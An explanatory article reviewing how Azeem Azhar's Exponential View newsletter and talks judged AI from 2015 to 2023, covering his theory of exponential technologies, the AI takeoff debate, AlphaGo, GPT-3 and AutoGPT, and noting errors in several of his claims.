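# How Azeem Azhar's Exponential View newsletter has covered AI since 2015

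## What is Exponential View, and how does Azhar think about technology?

Exponential View is a weekly newsletter about technology and society. Azeem Azhar, a British entrepreneur and former journalist, started it in 2015, and it has since grown to include a podcast and a small research business. AI has become its main subject. The dated issues record what Azhar expected of AI at each stage, before anyone knew the outcome.

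### From technology journalism to a research business

Azhar covered technology at The Guardian and The Economist, according to Asians in Tech's *Azeem Azhar*, a short profile from about 2021. In 2009 he founded PeerIndex, a data company that used machine learning to analyse social media. Brandwatch, a rival analytics firm, bought it in December 2014. He discussed those years with a media trade body in 2017 for FIPP's *Azeem Azhar*. He had been certain, correctly, that social networks would matter. He had also expected them to give people new ways to establish trust and reputation and to search their friends' knowledge, but he said they had produced "a vapid race-to-the-bottom" instead.

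After the sale he began to look across several fields. On the Singularity Radio podcast episode *How Exponential Technologies are Transforming Society*, he recalled noticing an AI boom, which he traced to breakthroughs around 2011 and 2012 in deep neural networks (many-layered programs that learn from data), and the falling price of solar panels and batteries. The newsletter dates from the same period. Issue 15, which Azhar quotes in Exponential View's *Seven years of exponential change*, is from June 2015, which puts the first weekly issue at around March.

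In its first years, the newsletter was a list of links. In issue 102 of Exponential View, from early 2017, Azhar sorted a few dozen of them under headings such as "Dept of the near future" and added a line or two of comment to the more important ones. AI had its own section, but the issue also covered Bitcoin, self-employment, a contraceptive algorithm and seven new exoplanets. He linked to a new podcast episode and two essays by readers, and ended with a paragraph about the film *I, Daniel Blake*, likening the British benefits system to "a giant algorithm". Issues like this are better evidence of what he was reading than of what he believed, because marking a link "MUST READ" is not the same as making a forecast.

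Harvard Business Review began distributing the podcast in 2019. The book followed in 2021 and a Bloomberg television series in 2023. By April 2026, Azhar and his managing director, Marija Gavrilov, were calling the business "a research studio, not a newsroom" in *Where we're taking Exponential View next* (Azeem and Marija, 2026). They had just hired Greg Williams, former editor of WIRED's British edition, as their first executive editor. He has since moved to Economist Enterprise, Talking Biz News reported.

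*Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026), an interview from that November, describes a London team of about ten. The team publishes the podcast, two newsletter editions a week, an annual estimate of the size of the generative-AI economy and a separate weekly for professional investors. AI agents do much of the monitoring and data collection. The team also keeps a searchable index of everything its members read. Azhar said he built it because a research house has to be consistent from week to week, and if he praises a technology and later turns against it, he must say so explicitly. By that rule, any change in his view of AI should be visible in the newsletter's issues.

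The readership figures come from Azhar, his hosts and his publishers, and they count different things. In 2017 he told FIPP that the list had just passed 20,000 subscribers and that half of them opened a typical issue. Diversion Books' *Azeem Azhar*, an undated page from his American publisher, puts the readership at 45,000. Gina Neff, introducing him at Cambridge in May 2022, said the newsletter had more than 200,000 readers, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript, *Azeem Azhar* (2022). Penguin (2022) used the figure of 200,000 for the paperback that November. Swedback reported nearly 170,000 subscribers on Substack, which hosts the newsletter, for November 2026. The lower number doesn't necessarily mean a decline, since "readers" may include people who see the newsletter forwarded or on other sites.

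### Commercial interests

Azhar has money at stake in the subject he writes about. Asians in Tech reported that by about 2021 he had invested in more than 30 start-ups, including some that were sold to Microsoft and Amazon. Neff listed AI first among the fields Azhar invests in, and NEXT Conference's *Azeem Azhar* also singles out AI.

He also sells advice. *Williams departs Wired for Exponential View* (Roush, 2026) reported that the business advises sovereign funds, AI labs and corporate leaders. SXSW London's *Azeem Azhar* lists Goldman Sachs, Accenture and Salesforce among the companies he has served as adviser, consultant or speaker. The work for AI labs bears most directly on his judgments, because he assesses what such labs make.

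Subscriptions are the largest source of revenue, Gavrilov told Swedback. The weekly for investors has tied the subscription business more closely to the markets. On 10 November 2026, *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) gave paying readers a view of AI companies that Azhar had sent to the investors' list the day before. The post had a sign-up link for that list near the top.

Most of these interests give Azhar a reason to say that AI matters and is moving fast. They do not favor every optimistic claim equally, because a professional investor who loses money on a bad forecast can cancel a subscription. Gavrilov disclosed where the business gets its income but not what Azhar himself holds, and Neff named sectors but not companies, so neither statement lets a reader match a particular judgment to a particular investment. Neff also mentioned that Azhar sat on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute,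 a British body that studies the ethics of AI.

### What makes a technology exponential

Azhar set out his general theory in his 2021 book, published in Britain as *Exponential* and in the United States as *The Exponential Age*. In its first chapter, *The Harbinger*, he defines an exponential increase as anything that goes up by a constant proportion. In a summary he recorded for a book club, also titled *The Exponential Age*, he says a technology qualifies if its price-performance, meaning what a buyer gets for a given sum, improves by more than 10% a year and those gains compound year after year.

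Small differences in the annual rate of improvement matter a great deal because the gains compound. Over ten years, performance grows by a factor of about 2.6 at 10% a year and about 29 at 40% a year.

| Improvement per year | Performance for the same money after ten years | Price of what first cost £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Azhar's threshold) | 2.6 times | £386 |
| 12.6% (his figure for solar panels) | 3.3 times | £305 |
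| 40% (doubling about every two years) | 29 times | £35 |
| 60% (his upper figure for computer chips) | 110 times | £9 |

The solar and chip figures come from the slides for *The Exponential Age* (Azhar, 2021), a talk given in the month of the book's release. Azhar also gave rates of 17% to 35% for various kinds of 3D printing. All of these technologies clear his threshold, but after a decade the fastest is ahead of the slowest by a factor of more than thirty. Calling a technology exponential in his sense is therefore little guide to its speed, and readers also need the rate. For AI, the slides charted the computing power used to train well-known systems, which is an input, rather than the price of a given result.

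His standard example is Moore's Law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that chips become twice as powerful for the same cost every 18 to 24 months. Azhar calls it a "social fact" rather than a law of physics, because chipmakers and their suppliers adopted it as a target and then worked to meet it. His illustrations can be less precise than his definitions. In the same chapter, he compares a Sinclair ZX81, a home computer from 1981, with a PC from ten years later. He says that the PC's processor was thousands of times more powerful and that speed had doubled every couple of years. But doubling every two years gives a factor of only 32 in a decade, and doubling every 18 months gives about 100.

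Price matters to Azhar because it determines who uses a technology. At Cambridge he gave the example of sequencing a human genome, which cost about $1 billion in 2000 and $100 or $200 by 2022. Only a handful of people could have afforded it in 2000, but at the later price doctors could make it routine, and new businesses could form around the data in ways nobody can predict.

### Why costs fall, and when they might stop

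"The Law of Accelerating Returns," a 2001 essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, shaped Azhar's thinking. Azhar thinks Kurzweil described exponential change well but never explained why it happens. His own explanation starts with the way people get better at making things with practice. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published a study of aircraft production which found that each time the total number of airframes ever built doubled, the cost of one more fell by about 15%. Azhar compares this to baking bread in lockdown, where the first loaf is flat and wastes flour, but by the eighth the baker knows what to do.

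Eight loaves are three doublings, so at Wright's rate the eighth costs 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, of the first. In general the cost of the *n*th unit is

$$C_n = C_1 \times n^{-0.234}$$

where the exponent comes from the 15% saving. The formula contains no date. Costs fall with cumulative production, so a steady yearly improvement requires output to keep doubling at a steady pace. With a 15% learning rate, total production must double about every 20 months to reach Azhar's threshold of 10% a year, and about every six months to reach 40%. Chips have managed the faster pace partly because, as he noted at Cambridge, their learning rate is much higher than that of most products.

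In Azhar's account, standard parts and networks also speed up the process. A standard component can be used in many products, which enlarges its market and spreads lessons between industries. He cites small satellites, whose launches rose sharply after 2013, once builders had settled on common dimensions. Networks of trade, finance and information then spread the goods and the know-how.

A single technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched S. Azhar borrows from Kurzweil the idea that long-run exponential growth is a series of these curves, with a new technique taking over as the old one flattens. He told Singularity Radio that one could argue about whether this theory was robust enough, but "I didn't find a better explanation than that". The theory's weak point is its assumption that a replacement will arrive in time,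 which has often happened but isn't guaranteed.

Adoption also follows an S-curve. A few enthusiasts start using a technology, many more people quickly follow, and growth slows once most people have it. Azhar claims that these curves are getting steeper. The telephone and the car each took more than 50 years to reach three-quarters of Americans, the internet and mobile phones took 25, and smartphones took under ten, according to an interview with him by the investment firm Baillie Gifford (2021). The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so no one can tell from a few years of fast growth where the curve will bend.

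### General-purpose technologies and the exponential gap

Azhar uses the economists' term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that can serve any part of an economy and whose indirect effects exceed its direct ones. Most fast-improving products change only one industry. His example is the part of north-west London where he lives, which was farmland in 1895. Within about 30 years, the car, the telephone and electricity had helped turn it into a suburb that looked much as it does today. They had also changed working life and labour law.

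He sees four such technologies at work now: computing, biological engineering, renewable energy and additive manufacturing (3D printing and its relatives). He does not list AI separately. At Cambridge he grouped it with computing and described the two as making calculation ever cheaper. This affects how he reads AI news, since on this view a system can matter enormously by being cheap and widespread, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

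The book's central idea is the exponential gap, the growing distance between technologies, which improve exponentially, and institutions, which adapt at what Azhar calls a linear rate. He uses "institutions" broadly, to include laws, companies, habits and norms. On Singularity Radio, he gave defamation and monopoly law as examples, because both rest on assumptions that online platforms no longer fit.

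This idea is useful for noticing problems, and Azhar presents it as an analytical tool. It is lopsided as a measurement because he gives percentages for the technologies but not for the institutions. He also allows exceptions in the book, such as how quickly governments built the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund around the end of the Second World War.

His remedy is to make institutions faster, because he thinks slowing technology down "seems to be impossible". He also insists that people shape technology, so he must think they can steer its direction but hardly change its pace. That is hard to reconcile with his own theory of costs. If learning depends on demand, then a tariff, a ban or a subsidy should change the pace too. On Singularity Radio, Azhar considered whether a fragmenting world economy would slow learning. He thought it wouldn't, because the separate markets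 would still be very large and engineers could test designs in simulation, increasingly with AI's help. He made the last point tentatively, noting that it was early days. He is cautious about forecasts in general. In the book-club summary, he said that people misjudge exponential change in both directions and are very unlikely to predict exactly what comes next.

### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as labelling images or playing the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would do most of the intellectual tasks that a human can. Both terms are widely used in the field and come up in connection with Azhar's work. In issue 102, he recommended a list of "narrow tasks" at which AI beat people. The World Economic Forum's *Azeem Azhar*, an undated profile, describes him as studying what the path towards AGI means for investment and growth.

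A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has many uses, whereas AGI would be a single system with many abilities. A large collection of narrow systems could therefore qualify as a general-purpose technology even if each could do only one job. The price curves Azhar favours follow the cost of a fixed task, so they track the progress of general-purpose technologies well but reveal little about how many different tasks one system can handle. The difference is visible in issue 102, where, alongside the list of tasks that machines had already won, Azhar linked to an analysis of M, an assistant that Facebook had meant to handle almost any request. He noted that M could deal with only 30% of requests without human help.

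## How did he judge deep learning and AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017?

Newsletter issues from 2015 and from March 2016, when AlphaGo played its most famous match, are hard to find, so the evidence of Azhar's early views on AI comes mostly from talks. The fullest record from 2015 is a November podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Azhar's fellow guests were Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and Tom Standage, deputy editor of The Economist.

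### Takeoff: plausible, but when?

Azhar said that "we're quite far away from a generalized intelligence". He distinguished AI, the attempt to replicate human intelligence or explore other kinds of mind, from machine learning, a technique for making predictions from data. He blamed the market for blurring the two. He also thought that research at the time barely touched what Shanahan called inner rehearsal, the ability to imagine an action and judge its result before taking it.

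That view shaped what he said about jobs. He cited a McKinsey study that split each worker's day into dozens of tasks and found that machines could take over many of them but no whole job. Standage was less reassured, and said that architects might be safe but not necessarily the people who work for them.

They also disagreed about takeoff, the idea that AI able to build better AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. Standage found it very unconvincing. Azhar thought it had "a sense of plausibility" and could not rule out systems that program better systems, but he said "it's the timing that's the issue."

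Standage's objection was that each improvement may be harder than the last. A system twice as good might be 256 times as hard to build, and then every new generation would take longer to arrive, even with AI doing the work. A simple model shows what the argument turns on. Suppose that a system twice as able does research twice as fast, and that each doubling of ability takes *d* times as much work as the one before. The time needed for the *n*th doubling is then

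$$T_n = T_1 \times \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

If *d* is below 2, the intervals shrink and progress keeps accelerating. If it is above 2, they lengthen, and at Standage's 256 each doubling takes 128 times as long as the last. Faster chips would help, but offsetting a factor of 128 takes seven doublings of computing power, or about 10 to 14 years at the pace of Moore's Law. AI would keep improving, at roughly one doubling per decade. Standage picked 256 as an illustration, so his argument shows that self-improvement need not lead to takeoff, but doesn't rule it out.

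Azhar did not dispute the scaling. He agreed that there were many such arguments, and added that neuroscientists find more complexity the deeper they look. But he answered with an analogy to magnetism. Before people understood magnetic fields, they could not measure or manipulate them, and magnetic rocks seemed useless. Building a mind might likewise look impossible because science has not yet noticed some quantity that matters. This is a fair reason not to call takeoff impossible, but it has no bearing on the size of *d*. Shanahan took a middle position. He expected a human-level AI to be able to improve itself, but agreed with Standage that the improvement need not be exponential.

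### The seven accelerants

Shanahan attributed the progress of machine learning to computing power, data and better algorithms. Azhar added three more causes, all to do with software and business. By May 2016, when he spoke at a conference for software companies, Azhar, then working for the Norwegian media group Schibsted, had a list of seven "accelerants". The organiser, Business of Software, published the transcript.

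| Accelerant | How it speeds up AI | Azhar's example |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | Cheap computing makes it practical to train large networks | A graphics chip (GPU) that processed images six times as fast as a high-end ordinary processor |
| Data | Systems have more examples to learn from | A forecast 44-fold rise in 11 years |
| Collaboration | Researchers share results and code within days | Music videos that outsiders made with Google's Deep Dream code |
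| "Software is eating the world" | More businesses become software problems, which AI can optimise | Uber |
| Modular software | A narrow system can improve one well-defined part | Viv, a voice assistant from the founders of Siri |
| Open source | Anyone can use the large labs' tools | Google's TensorFlow |
| The lock-in loop | Better products pay for better AI | Web search and video games |

Azhar's list leaves out better algorithms, which Shanahan had named. Azhar thought they mattered, but he assumed that a few laboratories would invent them and everyone else would copy them, and he told his audience not to compete there. But better algorithms were a large part of what happened next. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Its predecessor had used 48 processing units and 30 million practice games over several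 months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. The new program used four units and 4.9 million games over three days. David Silver, who led the work, concluded that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computing power.

### The AI lock-in loop

Azhar credited the last accelerant to a friend, Barney Pell. A company improves its product by adding AI. More people use the product, which generates data for training the AI. The product also gains market share and profit, and the company spends some of that profit on more AI. Competitors then have to do the same. Azhar said nobody could by then enter web search or make a major video game without AI, and he predicted that within five years nobody would be able to sell a drone that couldn't navigate by itself.

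He told the audience that since the best algorithms were free, a company should build a "data moat" from information only it had, such as its own customers' behaviour. When a listener worried that this favoured large companies, Azhar replied that Google would win at translation but did not know a small firm's customers.

He called the loop one of "increasing returns", but he gave no figure for how much a product gains from each extra round of data and money. Standage's objection applies here too, because the loop slows down if those gains shrink fast enough. The profits are also doubtful, because once every competitor must have AI, it becomes a cost of staying in business, and competition can wipe out the extra profit that was supposed to pay for the next round. The loop is a good explanation of why companies would keep spending on AI, but a weaker one of why AI would keep getting better.

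### Why he expected no new AI winter

Azhar told his audience that "it's different this time," but acknowledged that people in every earlier boom had thought the same and that each boom had ended in an AI winter. In an AI winter, disappointed backers withdraw and the field retreats to university laboratories.

His reason was that AI now had paying customers. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon had all released AI tools or services in the previous year or so, and IBM had promised $1 billion for Watson, its AI division. He put less weight on venture capital. Investment in AI companies had risen sevenfold in five years, but he said this could mean either a boom or a bubble, and he expected some investors to lose out.

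Azhar thought some kinds of AI were more mature than others. He asked the audience to place AI on the "hype cycle", a curve on which a new technology passes from inflated expectations through disillusionment to steady usefulness. About 20 people chose inflated expectations, four chose disillusionment and about 30 chose the recovery after it. Azhar thought image recognition and text understanding were well into the recovery, but systems for complex tasks were still near the peak of the hype. As evidence, he cited Amy, an assistant he used to arrange meetings by email, which he said failed more often than it succeeded.

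In *State of AI* (2017), the text of a talk from March 2017, he looked at the same question through the work of Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions. In her model, speculators fund a new technology, a crash follows, and the technology spreads through the economy only after that. The process takes 40 to 50 years. Azhar dated the computing revolution from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and treated the dot-com crash as its turning point. He suggested, with a question mark, that AI belongs to that revolution, which would mean that its crash is already over and the long spread lies ahead. If AI is instead a revolution in its own right, Perez's model implies that a crash is still to come.

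### AlphaGo and the other narrow successes

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, as the University of Alberta's *2017 ComputerGo* (2017) records. At the software conference two months later, Azhar said it had won "a few years before most computer scientists thought" a machine would. But CNA, an American research organisation, says most experts had expected to wait another 15 to 20 years.

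He took AlphaGo's win as evidence that AI was advancing quickly, but not that it was becoming general. His slides listed AlphaGo under "better than human", along with chess, video games and image recognition. But he said, "We're nowhere near this generalised AI." He thought the field was closer to it than ten years earlier, but probably only as close as people back then had believed they were. He warned that Siri and Viv could seem general when they were a "mish mash" of narrow services.

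Azhar wrongly said that AlphaGo had learned from 30 million human games. DeepMind's researchers reported in Nature in 2016 that they had used about 30 million board positions from human games. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), those positions came from 100,000 games, all by top amateurs. Smithsonian Magazine also mentions 30 million games, but AlphaGo played those against itself. Azhar gave AlphaGo's hardware as 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, which matches the largest version in the Nature paper, but DeepMind used 48 of Google's own specialised chips for the match with Lee.

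His other main example was ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. He wrongly described the error rate as an average over the top five entries. It is the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The fall he cited, from 28% to 7%, is correct for the winning programs of 2010 and 2014. He was also right that machines beat the human score in 2015, when the winner's error rate dropped below 4%. However, the human error rate of about 5% came from one practised researcher, and it applies only to sorting photographs into the contest's 1,000 categories.

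Azhar said that DeepMind's system was 132% better than the average human at Pong, but its score was 132% of a professional tester's, which made it about a third better than the tester. He noted that a single design had mastered dozens of games "in quite a generalised way". This was a real advance, although DeepMind trained the network from scratch for each game.

None of these errors changes the direction of the trend, but the one about human games makes AlphaGo look like a better example of his data accelerant than it was, because the program generated most of its own training data.

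Some of his other examples were weaker. He mentioned that Unanimous AI had picked the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby at odds of 540 to 1. That was a single race, and the company pools guesses from a group of people.

### Hits and misses in the newsletter

By March 2017 Azhar was saying that "AI beating humans is very, very normal", with a new example almost every week. He cited speech recognition with a 5.9% error rate, which he called far better than humans. The Microsoft researchers who had reported that figure the previous autumn had found professional transcribers about equally accurate.

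Azhar was less triumphant in issue 102, a few weeks earlier. He linked to an AI that could beat top-ranking players of the video game Super Smash Bros. after a couple of weeks of training, and to DeepCoder, a code-writing program by researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge. He repeated a press description of DeepCoder as "stealing from other programs". DeepCoder actually predicted which of a small set of operations a task was likely to need, then searched for a combination that worked. Its programs were only a few lines long.

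The same issue included two setbacks. Facebook was scaling back its assistant M, which could rarely manage without human help, and a major American hospital had decided to stop working with IBM Watson. Azhar added "inflated expectations?" in brackets to the Watson news, though he had cited Watson the year before as a sign of commercial commitment to AI. This mix of results fits the distinction he had drawn in 2016, since machines were winning at tasks with a clear score and struggling where people could ask for anything. He still thought companies had to use AI. He was struck by an article about Facebook that showed the firm's conviction that it could no longer build good consumer products without AI's predictions.

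### Were the experts too cautious?

On 30 May 2017 Azhar posted *Will AI outperform humans in the next 10 years?*, a short comment on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and collaborators at Oxford and Yale. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing school essays by 2026 and at surgery by 2053. They gave a 50% chance that it would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, and the same chance that it would automate all jobs within 120 years.

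Azhar suspected that these dates were too late. He argued that solar power forecasts had shown that "insiders are among the most conservative in their own field". He cited AlphaGo, which had just beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, as evidence of how fast AI was progressing. He said it had used a tenth of the power of the previous year's system, which he described as running on GPUs. But the 2016 system had already run on Google's specialised chips, so better algorithms explain more of the saving than he suggested.

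Azhar himself had described a counterexample in a talk two months earlier. He said the founders of AI, meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, had expected to match human intelligence within about a decade. These insiders were far too optimistic, whereas experts on solar power and Go had been too pessimistic, so we can't predict the direction of a forecast's error just from knowing that an insider made it.

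The survey's answers also depended on the wording of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The gap between 45 years for all tasks and 120 for all jobs also suggests this. Because the forecasts changed with the question, it is hard to call them too cautious. Azhar offered no date of his own and ended by asking how fast progress would really be.

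### AlphaZero

AlphaGo returned to the newsletter that autumn in the headline of issue 136, *AlphaGo & reinforcement learning; humans help robots* (2017). DeepMind had just announced AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017) explained that the program played against itself, and its neural network learned from those games to predict good moves and the eventual winner. The improved network then played better games and learned from those. AlphaZero followed in early December, applying the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a review on a computer science blog, noted that AlphaZero needed only the rules of a game and "copious hardware".

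Azhar covered it the following week. HackerNoon's copies of the issue, *Trusting AI, bitcoin and the future media* (2017), and of the March talk have the byline "Asad", but both are Azhar's. The HackerNoon account is @azeem, and the writer of the December issue says he curates Exponential View. *Exponential View* (Azhar, 2018), an outlook for the coming year on a site of the engineering body IEEE, names Azhar as the curator.

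Azhar was most interested in how AlphaZero searched. It used its network to choose promising chess positions and examined only 80,000 a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. He called this "an important step forward", because many practical problems have too many possibilities for a computer to try them all. He also cited a caveat from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that AlphaZero still required a great deal of human engineering.

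The saving was smaller than the ratio suggests, because running a neural network on a position takes far more computation than Stockfish's quick evaluation. AlphaZero could look ahead in chess because it had the exact rules, so it knew what position a move would produce. Looking ahead this way was a form of the inner rehearsal that Azhar had found missing from AI in 2015, but it worked only inside a game. A robot or a business has no exact rules to work from and must first learn what its actions will do, and selective search does not solve that problem.

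Azhar included work on that problem in the same issue. HackerNoon's fuller copy has a link about Berkeley researchers who had taught a robot to predict the consequences of its actions, and another about a race between an autonomous drone and the best human pilot, which the human won by 20%. Azhar also linked to an article giving five reasons why most AI projects would still need plenty of data, even though systems that learned by practice seemed to need less.

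## What did he make of large language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4?

In October 2019 Azhar had Gary Marcus on his podcast. Azhar had cited Marcus's doubts about AlphaZero two years earlier, but Marcus's objection was now broader. According to the notes for *Beyond Deep Learning with Gary Marcus* (Azhar, 2019), Marcus believed that researchers had to move past deep learning to make true advances in machine intelligence. The two also discussed newborn ibexes, wild goats that can keep their footing on steep slopes soon after birth. Marcus uses such animals to argue that minds start with a lot of built-in structure and don't learn everything from data.

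OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, was betting the other way. It kept one kind of deep network and made it larger.

### Scaling, and why GPT-3 was a test of it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to what it has so far and repeats. Scaling means improving such a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more text and more computing power, while leaving its design mostly alone. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that the gains followed a regular curve. As long as data and computing power don't run short, a model's prediction error *L* depends on its number of parameters *N* roughly as

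$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

This curve has the same form as Wright's learning curve for aircraft but is much flatter. Each doubling of a model's size cuts its error by only about 5%, so large gains require enormous increases in size.

GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion, and the formula predicts about 30% less error for a jump of that size. But nobody could work out from the formula what a model with 30% less error would be able to do, so OpenAI had to build one to find out.

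Axios (2020) described GPT-3's early results that July. The model had trained on half a trillion words and was ten times the size of its closest competitor. It could continue a few lines of Walt Whitman in his style and write workable computer code, but it lost coherence when dealing with more than a few paragraphs.

### "Gutenberg's first press"

Newsletter issues on GPT-2 and GPT-3 are hard to find, so the best record of Azhar's first reaction is what he told Axios. He saw GPT-3 as a major step forward in handling knowledge. A search engine organises the web but leaves the user to find the answer, while GPT-3 tried to give the answer. He thought people who dwelt on its flaws were missing its significance. "I'm pretty sure Gutenberg's first press wasn't as good as the modern press," he said.

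Azhar has reasoned this way about technology for most of his life. He told Singularity Radio that in 1995 he listened over the internet to electronic music from stations in Seattle and Portland, streamed at 16 kilobits a second. The sound was poor, but "you knew it was going to get better". By the age of 14 he had owned three computers and had seen that each was better than the last.

The habit served him well here, since GPT-3's successors did get much better. But the comparison with Gutenberg overrates GPT-3. An early press was slow, but it printed what the typesetter had set, whereas GPT-3 could produce fluent sentences that were false. The directness Azhar admired made these errors harder to catch, because someone using a search engine can at least see where an answer comes from.

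Suraj Amonkar of the AI company Fractal Analytics called GPT-3 the best language model in the field, but told Axios that it probably had no "semantic understanding of the underlying words". If he was right, a better version of the same machine might lack that understanding too. Azhar's analogy depends on the assumption that the flaws were a matter of degree.

### The interview with Sam Altman

Azhar interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an episode dated 7 October 2020. According to the notes for *How GPT-3 Is Shaping Our AI Future* (Azhar, 2020), they discussed what GPT-3 meant for research towards "a true artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Azhar also asked whether AGI might reduce or worsen inequality, and how governance should change as technology companies grew more powerful.

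The notes list the questions Azhar thought worth asking but not the answers, so we can't tell from them how near he thought AGI was. In 2016 he had said that the field was nowhere near generalised AI, but he was now treating a single product as a possible step towards it.

The questions about governance predated GPT-3. Azhar's further reading included his own 2019 episode "Governance in the Age of AI" and a WIRED article on OpenAI's plans to sell access to its text generator. Those plans gave Altman a commercial reason to present GPT-3 as the start of something bigger.

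### One technology among four, 2021 and 2022

Azhar's 2021 book came out 16 months after GPT-3, but he had written much of it before the model appeared. At Cambridge in May 2022, he told the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy that he had planned to spend December 2019 to May 2020 locked in his study, and that "it all went to plan". GPT-3 came out just as that period ended.

He did write a chapter that dealt with language models, but he cut it for length. It covered word vectors, a technique from around 2014 that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that related words have similar lists. Arithmetic on the lists then picks out relationships:

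$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

On Singularity Radio, Azhar illustrated word vectors with the analogy "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse." He valued them because they exposed biases implicit in a whole body of writing. He mentioned GPT only as a later development. In this account, a language model is mainly a way of studying society, a smaller role than he had given GPT-3 in 2020.

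The slides for Azhar's September 2021 talk cover four areas, which are AI, biology, energy and manufacturing. The AI slide charts the computing power used in training, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It grew 300,000-fold in about five years, doubling every three and a half months. Moore's Law would have given a six- to tenfold increase.

The chart has no GPT model on it. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. At the chart's pace, the largest training run would have grown about 600-fold by the time GPT-3 came out. So the trend Azhar presented in 2021 had already slowed sharply, and anyone who extended his line would have expected far bigger models than anybody built. GPT-3's abilities came from using a similar amount of computing power on language instead of Go.

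At Cambridge, he used pictures to show how AI had progressed. He first showed what a program had drawn in 2016 when asked for a baseball player throwing a ball, which he remembered as "mind boggling" at the time. Then he showed an image from the week before his talk, of Mount Everest as a cake in the style of digital art. He pointed out that the system could not have copied it, because no such cake exists. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks these systems only retrieve what they have seen, though the training data would have included many images of mountains and cakes.

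Azhar also described an Irish schoolgirl who had never programmed before. She built a system that checked cervical smears more accurately than a typical doctor, at least in the laboratory, using methods that Stanford researchers had described only three years earlier. He told the story to show how fast knowledge spreads. Her system also used image recognition, and he did not mention language models in the talk.

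The podcast had a similar balance. *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View*, a listing of its episodes, has 20 titles from October 2021 to February 2022. Five are about energy or climate and four mention AI, but none mentions language models. For his 2022 trends episode, Azhar chose Web 3.0, "sci-fi tech" and the metaverse. Titles are weak evidence of what he said, and he may well have discussed GPT-3 with guests. But he probably did not single out language models as the next major technology in the year before ChatGPT.

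He did think AI as a whole was speeding up. On Singularity Radio, about a year after the book's release, he said the complexity of AI models had grown much faster than Moore's Law over the previous six years. Complexity is another input, and he was more confident about the growth of the inputs than about what they would produce.

### After ChatGPT: trying out AutoGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022, and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Newsletter issues on either launch are hard to find. Azhar's most detailed early account of the new models is *AI's Copernican moment*, an Exponential View article he posted on LinkedIn in the spring of 2023. He began it with "a confession" that he was struggling to keep up with the experiments and research on language models.

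He was most excited about AutoGPT, a type of program that runs a language model in a loop. The user gives it a broad objective. The model breaks this into tasks, attempts one using other software, reads the result and decides what to do next. Azhar and his team had tried it and found the process "strikingly similar" to how a person divides up a complex job. By connecting models to other systems, he wrote, people were building a "super system" that could do much more than a chatbot. He reported "impressive results" but noted that people were still figuring out how to use such programs effectively.

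He did not say which objectives the team had set or how often the program met them. This matters because errors accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the program cannot repair its mistakes, the chance of completing *n* steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If a program gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A program can therefore plan sensibly and still fail most of its longer tasks, but a modest gain in reliability lets it complete many more of them. Azhar was right to expect these systems to mature, though watching one divide up a task revealed little about how close it was to being useful.

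Azhar singled out one limitation, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of roughly 6,000 words. He mentioned that some users worked around this by having GPT-4 invent a compressed language to record earlier parts of a conversation. The workaround helps only if the model can recover what it left out. Odd strings of symbols can also take up more of the window than their length suggests, because models break unfamiliar text into smaller pieces.

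His predictions were loose. He suggested that language models might move software from rigid applications to "understanding-based" ones that could accept almost any input, but he did not address doubts about whether the models understood anything. He had also read a paper on using them to decode sperm whale calls, and joked that people might understand another species before 2286, the date in a *Star Trek* film. A model can learn from recordings which click is likely to follow another, but no translated text exists to connect the clicks with meanings.

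He ended the article with Copernicus and Gutenberg, who had forced people to change their view of the world, and asked whether his readers were "the priests or the scientists". In this analogy, anyone who doubts the scale of the change is a priest. Singularity Group sponsored the article and used it to advertise an executive course on exponential technology.

### Old interviews and an old theory

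AI soon became the podcast's main subject. In 2023 Azhar recorded short commentaries about its effects on jobs and the web, and he repeated earlier conversations with AI researchers and critics. *Azeem's Picks* (Azhar, 2023) repeated the Altman interview on 3 May, with an introduction that described it as more relevant than ever. A week later Azhar repeated his interview with Marcus, whom he introduced as a contrarian.

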